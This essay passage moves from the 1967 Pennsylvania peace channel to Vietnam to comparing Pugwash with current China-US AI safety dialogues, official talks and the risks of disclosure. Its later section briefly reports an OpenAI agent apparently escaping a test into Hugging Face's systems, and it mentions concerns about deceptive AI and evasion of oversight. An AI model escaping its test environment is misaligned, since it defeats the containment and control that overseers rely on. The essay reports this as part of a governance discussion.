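Bo called the August message "clearly significant" and cabled it to Hanoi. On 11 September, North Vietnam rejected it as an ultimatum. It said that the United States had attached conditions to its offer to stop the bombing, and had sent the message after escalating its attacks and while threatening more. North Vietnam also demanded that American troops leave South Vietnam, but it made only the end of the bombing a requirement for talks.

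Washington replied a few days later that there had been a misunderstanding and that its offer contained "neither conditions nor threats". It pointed out that it had kept its aircraft away from Hanoi since 25 August and had now dropped the time limit. Bo received the two Frenchmen warmly, offered them drinks and passed on Ho's question about the health of Aubrac's family. He would not open the sealed envelope in front of them.

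He would not meet Kissinger either, though Marcovich had urged him to. Later in September Kissinger sent word that the governments were having great trouble understanding each other through intermediaries, who could not replace direct contact, "no matter how trustworthy" they were.

On 29 September Johnson made the offer public in a speech in San Antonio, Texas. The United States would stop the bombardment "when this will lead promptly to productive discussions", and it assumed that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. The offer became known as the San Antonio formula. Johnson's "when" was fairly close in meaning to the "if" that the Frenchmen had removed six weeks earlier.

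At the beginning of October Bo seemed to offer a way forward. He described three ways in which Washington could stop the bombing:

- It could announce the halt publicly, before or after it happened.
- It could give private notice in advance through Kissinger and the Frenchmen, with an official message to follow.
- It could simply stop, and confirm this afterwards in an official but secret message.

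Bo also described Trinh's January statement as a "solemn engagement" to talk once the bombing had ended unconditionally. This was a firmer commitment than Trinh's own words, which were only that talks "could" follow. Marcovich took careful notes, flew to Rome to go through them with Aubrac, and sent the text to Kissinger in Boston by special delivery. Two days after the meeting, Bo denied having used the phrase. Marcovich strongly objected, but he could not make North Vietnam stand by the phrase.

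On 8 October the Frenchmen delivered the most specific American offer so far. Washington would tell Hanoi in advance the exact date the bombing would stop, and propose a date and place for talks, if Hanoi would promptly enter into productive discussions. In the written note, Washington did not repeat the "no advantage" wording, but said the offer was in line with the August proposal. Bo thanked Kissinger for his personal efforts and said any reply would come through the same channel.

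Later that month North Vietnam refused to receive Kissinger or comment on the American proposals while the United States was escalating the war. Bo then stopped seeing the Frenchmen. Kissinger's next Pugwash-related trip was to the Moscow meeting on missile defence in December.

### A lost chance?

*Settlement of the Conflict* generally treats intermediaries with suspicion, since they all wanted to succeed and nearly all wanted the bombing stopped. It describes the Romanians as poor reporters who failed to distinguish between talks, negotiations and terms of settlement. Marcovich and Aubrac also wanted the bombing stopped, but the analysts found no evidence that this had distorted the two men's reports. They thought the exchanges had "been handled with great care and accuracy" and praised Kissinger's skill. Even so, they concluded that the channel had achieved little beyond clarifying the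 "no advantage" formula, and that later American statements had made it unclear again.

Marcovich and Aubrac were careful couriers with excellent access, but they achieved very little because neither government would offer what the other required. They could not improve an offer themselves, whereas an American physicist who failed to convince a Soviet colleague about missile defence could come back with a better argument. The governments wanted them to relay each other's words, and Hanoi still called the American text conditional after the one change they made to it.

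Brigham thinks the channel nearly succeeded. In his view, the raids ended the secret talks and helped the hard-liners in Hanoi, who could now say the United States was not serious. North Vietnam then sent more men south for the Tet Offensive, its attack across South Vietnam in January 1968.

Hershberg doubts that Hanoi was ready to negotiate. He thinks it "strung Washington along" while preparing for Tet, and that Pennsylvania moved things forward "only slightly", by prompting the San Antonio speech. He cites a captured document in which the North Vietnamese party leader, Le Duan, told fighters in the South not to depend on negotiations. An American reporter obtained it in mid-1967, so the August raids cannot have caused that attitude. Hershberg also warns that the North Vietnamese records are still badly incomplete. On the available evidence, the raids probably deprived the two governments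 of a chance to find out whether they could talk, but the case that they prevented a peace settlement is much weaker.

McNamara argued that negotiations by late 1967 would have spared most of the war's victims, since 19,562 of the more than 58,000 Americans who eventually lost their lives had died in battle by the end of that year. But talks opened in Paris in May 1968 and did not produce a ceasefire until 1973. Starting a few months earlier might not have shortened them much.

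Aubrac concluded that "our Pugwash friends woke up too late." After the war, Pham Van Dong always told him that the attempt would have worked a year earlier, and Aubrac agreed. Dong may have been being kind to an old friend, but his view fits Hershberg's opinion that the Polish effort of late 1966 was the most promising of the period.

Participants disagree with Hershberg about whether Pennsylvania led to the Paris talks. McNamara, who later became a Pugwashite, said that it prepared the ground for the San Antonio formula, which he called the foundation for those talks. Nguyen Khac Huynh, a former North Vietnamese official, agreed. *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* quotes him as saying that the contacts encouraged officials working on a negotiating strategy, and that Hanoi "gave you our answer after Tet".

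Hershberg credits military and political events instead. On 31 March 1968, after Tet and facing a strong challenge from antiwar Democrats, Johnson sharply limited the bombing and announced that he would not run again. Three days later Hanoi agreed to direct discussions, although the bombing had not completely stopped. These terms looked more like the August message's fallback of talks during reduced bombing than the full halt the Frenchmen had spent the autumn trying to arrange.

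## How AI governance writers use the Pugwash example

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Noema*, its editor Nathan Gardels writes that Pugwash "proved influential in achieving several milestones in the control of nuclear weapons". He lists the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and says Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize for these efforts. He then compares it with the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting he was writing about, so he is not a neutral observer.

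The historical record supports much less than this. The final test-ban treaty did not use the Pugwash monitoring plan, and nobody has shown that the Soviet scientists who changed their views on missile defence persuaded their leaders to do the same. Gardels offers no evidence that Pugwash contributed to the other agreements on his list.

Slaughter and Chehadé wrote *AI's Pugwash Moment* in 2023, on the 66th anniversary of the first conference. They want scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI that can win support at every level, from local to global. Such a gathering would be very different from the small, private meetings at Pugwash.

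Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) make a more modest comparison in a footnote to *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, and note that Soviet scientists at Pugwash also had closer government ties than their American counterparts. The Soviet archives support this point about the Soviet scientists. Fynn Heide became executive director of the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

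Other writers mention Cold War cooperation without naming Pugwash. Participants at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing said that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), also cites nuclear and cyber precedents. Because official treaties and hotlines also count as coordination, these claims are easier to defend than claims about Pugwash, but they are not evidence that unofficial talks work.

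### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by Russell's research centre, CHAI. They have held four more dialogues since.

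| Meeting | Partner of the Safe AI Forum | What the participants called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None listed | Joint research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
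| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safeguards against deceptive AI, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint protection against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In London the participants warned that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill could within a year have some of the cyberattack methods that states use. *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks From Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), a Chinese-language notice from the institute Zhang founded, summarises the declaration. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* adds that the participants were also concerned about the risk of losing control over increasingly autonomous systems.

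Most participants are academics, but some come from companies. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include a researcher from Anthropic and executives from the Chinese firms Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the first four statements. The organisers publish the statements and the signatories' names, but not the discussions.

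Serving officials usually join the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at the end. After the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers say those in Beijing were enthusiastic. In Venice, the scientists presented to policymakers and former heads of state. IDAIS describes no similar session with serving American officials for these four meetings. Pugwash had the same weakness in its early years, when its reports reached the Soviet leadership more reliably than they reached the White House.

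Zhang has said that many governments, "including China", used the statements as a source for their policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a press release from FAR.AI, then the Safe AI Forum's parent organisation, quotes him but does not name a policy. Zhang is also one of the conveners, so his claim is weak evidence.

Better evidence comes from a Carnegie Endowment study (2025) of the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The researchers found that Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and grew as senior figures took part in international forums and domestic debates. This suggests that foreign contact helped, but over several years and through many events, of which IDAIS was only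 one.

### Other unofficial talks, and the official ones

The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. The Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua security centre run a separate dialogue on AI and international security. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites the Tsinghua side's published interim report on this dialogue as one of the few descriptions of what such talks have covered.

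Some contacts are much looser. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a visit by three experts who spoke at forums in Shanghai and Beijing about losing control of AI. They also talked to people in hallways, over meals and in private side meetings. These conversations are hard to connect to any government decision, partly because little about them is public.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with poor results. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

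Official contact increased in 2026. Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

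On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his description of the incident channel, which would let each government warn the other directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

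Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

IDAIS called for incident reporting in Venice two years before the incident channel, but that doesn't show the scientists were responsible for it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also proposed an "AI red phone". Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, so officials could easily have thought of another one without a scientific conference. The ABM case is hard to settle because it rests on the same kind of evidence, a match between a proposal and a later agreement.

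### How to talk without giving away secrets

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to treat a dialogue as a joint investigation rather than a negotiation. They suggest neutral funders, a venue in a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, time to socialise, and smaller working groups when the main group gets stuck. They also recommend that participants keep who said what confidential, and that organisers consider inviting people from other countries so that the event looks less like a contest. Pugwash was doing most of this by the early 1960s.

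They also say that participants should understand the limits of each other's influence, so that nobody feels betrayed when a colleague's employer or government does something else. Khrushchev overestimated the American scientists' influence on their government when he read their signatures on the black-box plan.

Their warnings about politics would also have been familiar to Pugwash participants. Outsiders may accuse participants in AI talks of helping an adversary, as Senator Dodd did with Pugwash, and damage the careers of the people most concerned about safety. A less familiar worry is that talking about powerful AI may make people want to build it.

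IAPS has also examined two ways sensitive information could leak through talks. Guest and Williams call one proliferation, in which a participant spreads knowledge of how to build systems with military or other dangerous uses. Sharing safety techniques can have this effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. This makes the model easier to control, but also more useful for whatever its owner wants, so an American who explains an improvement in the technique to a Chinese colleague may make Chinese models both safer and more capable.

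The other risk is "unintended capabilities disclosure", when someone reveals, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's systems are. A scientist might do this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally by mentioning which research a company is funding. A rival could then target a weakness, or act more boldly because it has less reason to fear unknown capabilities. It is unclear whether disclosure would also speed up the AI race. In one formal model, disclosure makes the race more dangerous, but in a later one it does so only if a small technical lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

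Guest and Williams think that many useful topics carry little of either risk:

- How developers assess a model's risks before release, and how they use outside auditors and testers who try to make it misbehave.
- Which red lines no developer should cross, and which risks need an international agreement.
- What researchers should avoid publishing, and whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.
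- How a catastrophic accident or act of misuse might happen.
- Safety methods that do little to make models more capable, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally.
- Tests for abilities that would help a model evade human oversight.

These restrictions probably cost less than they seem to, since anyone could follow the strategic stability argument without secret data.

Guest and Williams do not discuss spying on attendees. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, written for philanthropists, partly addresses this. It recommends telling participants that their counterparts may report everything to their own governments, debriefing participants afterwards, and asking for evidence for any claim about capabilities. It also advises against funding any dialogue with no link to policymakers.

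### Access, timing and trust

The ABM case suggested that unofficial talks need participants with access to leaders, governments with their own reasons to want a deal, and trust built through frequent contact.

Chinese scientists seem to have fairly good access to their government. Senior officials have received IDAIS participants twice. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and in July warned publicly about self-improving AI. However, a Chinese scientist with good access may have less freedom to speak, as Soviet scientists at Pugwash did.

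It is harder to see how scientists would gain access to the American government. In October 2026, around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). In Shenzhen the next month, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But both governments are still working out their positions and recruiting experts, as ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* argues, so outsiders may get a hearing on narrower questions. At the moment, scientists have a poor chance in Washington if they want a strong global regulator, and a better one if they can help officials decide what counts as a serious incident.

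The evidence on timing is stronger than it was a year ago. Trump and Xi have discussed AI at several summits and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Both countries also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with powerful models. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open Chinese model helped contain it.

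But the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In a 2024 *New York Times* article, Tobin quoted the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan as saying that each country feared the other would "zoom ahead" if it slowed down for safety. It seems possible for the two countries to cooperate on warnings and shared testing methods, but not yet to agree on limits to what either may build.

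Trust is the hardest condition to judge from outside. IDAIS has met five times in two and a half years, and Yao, Bengio, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all of the first four statements. Yao also taught in the United States for decades, which no Soviet delegate could have done. But more than thirty people signed in Shanghai, many for the first time, and participants spend only a few days together each year. A smaller group like SADS, meeting between the main conferences, would probably build more trust.

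### How AI differs from missiles

Gardels thinks that only disinterested scientists who know AI "from the inside" can counter the companies racing to build it. But companies now hold most of the inside knowledge of the best models. Wiesner and Ruina learned about missile defence in government work and could use that knowledge for years, whereas an AI researcher who leaves a leading company is soon out of date. Current employees know more, but their employers may gain or lose money from any rule under discussion.

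Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) found this conflict in a survey of experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The respondents ranked companies lowest among the groups involved in AI governance, and thought academics more trustworthy but lacking in power. The students propose inviting the engineers who develop the models instead of company policy staff. The engineers would bring more knowledge, but their employers could still forbid them to give the most useful answers.

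The speed of change in AI is a more serious problem. Eight years passed between the Udaipur conference and the ABM Treaty. In September 2024 the scientists in Venice expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, though many thought it could happen very soon. By April 2026 they were warning about cyberattacks within a year. Defenders of dialogue can reply that a channel should exist before an emergency, and that incident reporting will stay useful as models change. These are good reasons to start now, but they don't solve the problem of a technical agreement taking eight years to reach.

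Limits on AI are also harder to check. Satellites could photograph missile launchers and large radars, but a developer can copy a model in minutes and train one in a data centre that looks like any other. The IDAIS participants in Venice proposed independent audits, software that records what a developer does, and monitoring devices on AI chips. These devices resemble the black boxes of 1962. Even if scientists agreed on the devices, governments would still have to settle how much inspection to accept.

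Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the official dialogue should not aim for arms control. Ebner and colleagues likewise think cooperation is most feasible on incident reporting, training and a common vocabulary for risks. Neither government has to reveal much to cooperate on these, but such cooperation doesn't restrain anyone.

Finally, AI researchers still disagree about whether future systems could escape human control, whereas nobody at Pugwash in 1957 doubted that hydrogen bombs worked. Most of the IDAIS signatories fear losing control of AI, so their consensus is weak evidence of what other scientists think. One contributor to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, wants scientists in the talks partly because they would focus on technical problems and not discuss existential risk with "an alarmist attitude".

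Scientists who disagree can still have reason to meet, though. The American and Soviet scientists disagreed about missile defence for years, and that disagreement gave them most of what they had to discuss. AI scientists can also work on dangers that most of them agree are real, as the London participants did with cyberattacks.

### Private talks and public declarations

More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons on 16 July 2026, after a three-day assembly of more than 200 people at the papal estate near Rome. The laureates warned that humans were losing control over decisions about nuclear war, and called on leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races and on the public to mobilise (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

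Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist and the president of Pugwash, spoke there. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026), she said that AI could help monitor international commitments, but that using it in nuclear weapons systems could bring "a period of dangerous uncertainty". She was especially worried about algorithms that interpret satellite images or military situations for commanders.

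Pugwash also held a workshop on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome that month, and in June it announced a new fellow for science and security. Its mission now covers emerging technologies as well as weapons of mass destruction. Its recent AI work is mainly about how AI affects nuclear weapons, while IDAIS has addressed the control of AI itself.

A public declaration can reach voters and show governments that respected people are worried. But signatories cannot easily use one to test an idea they might later drop, and a government scientist may not be free to sign it. Private talks leave room for tentative ideas and for government scientists, but the public cannot tell whether anything came of them. IDAIS tries to combine the two approaches by holding private talks and then publishing a statement. Guest and colleagues think this helps because each country can see that the other's experts are worried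 too. However, a statement can also annoy one of the governments, as Pugwash found.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two governments were moving in the direction of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI well before the laureates met. The Rome signatories might still see the understanding, reached four months after their meeting, as a success.
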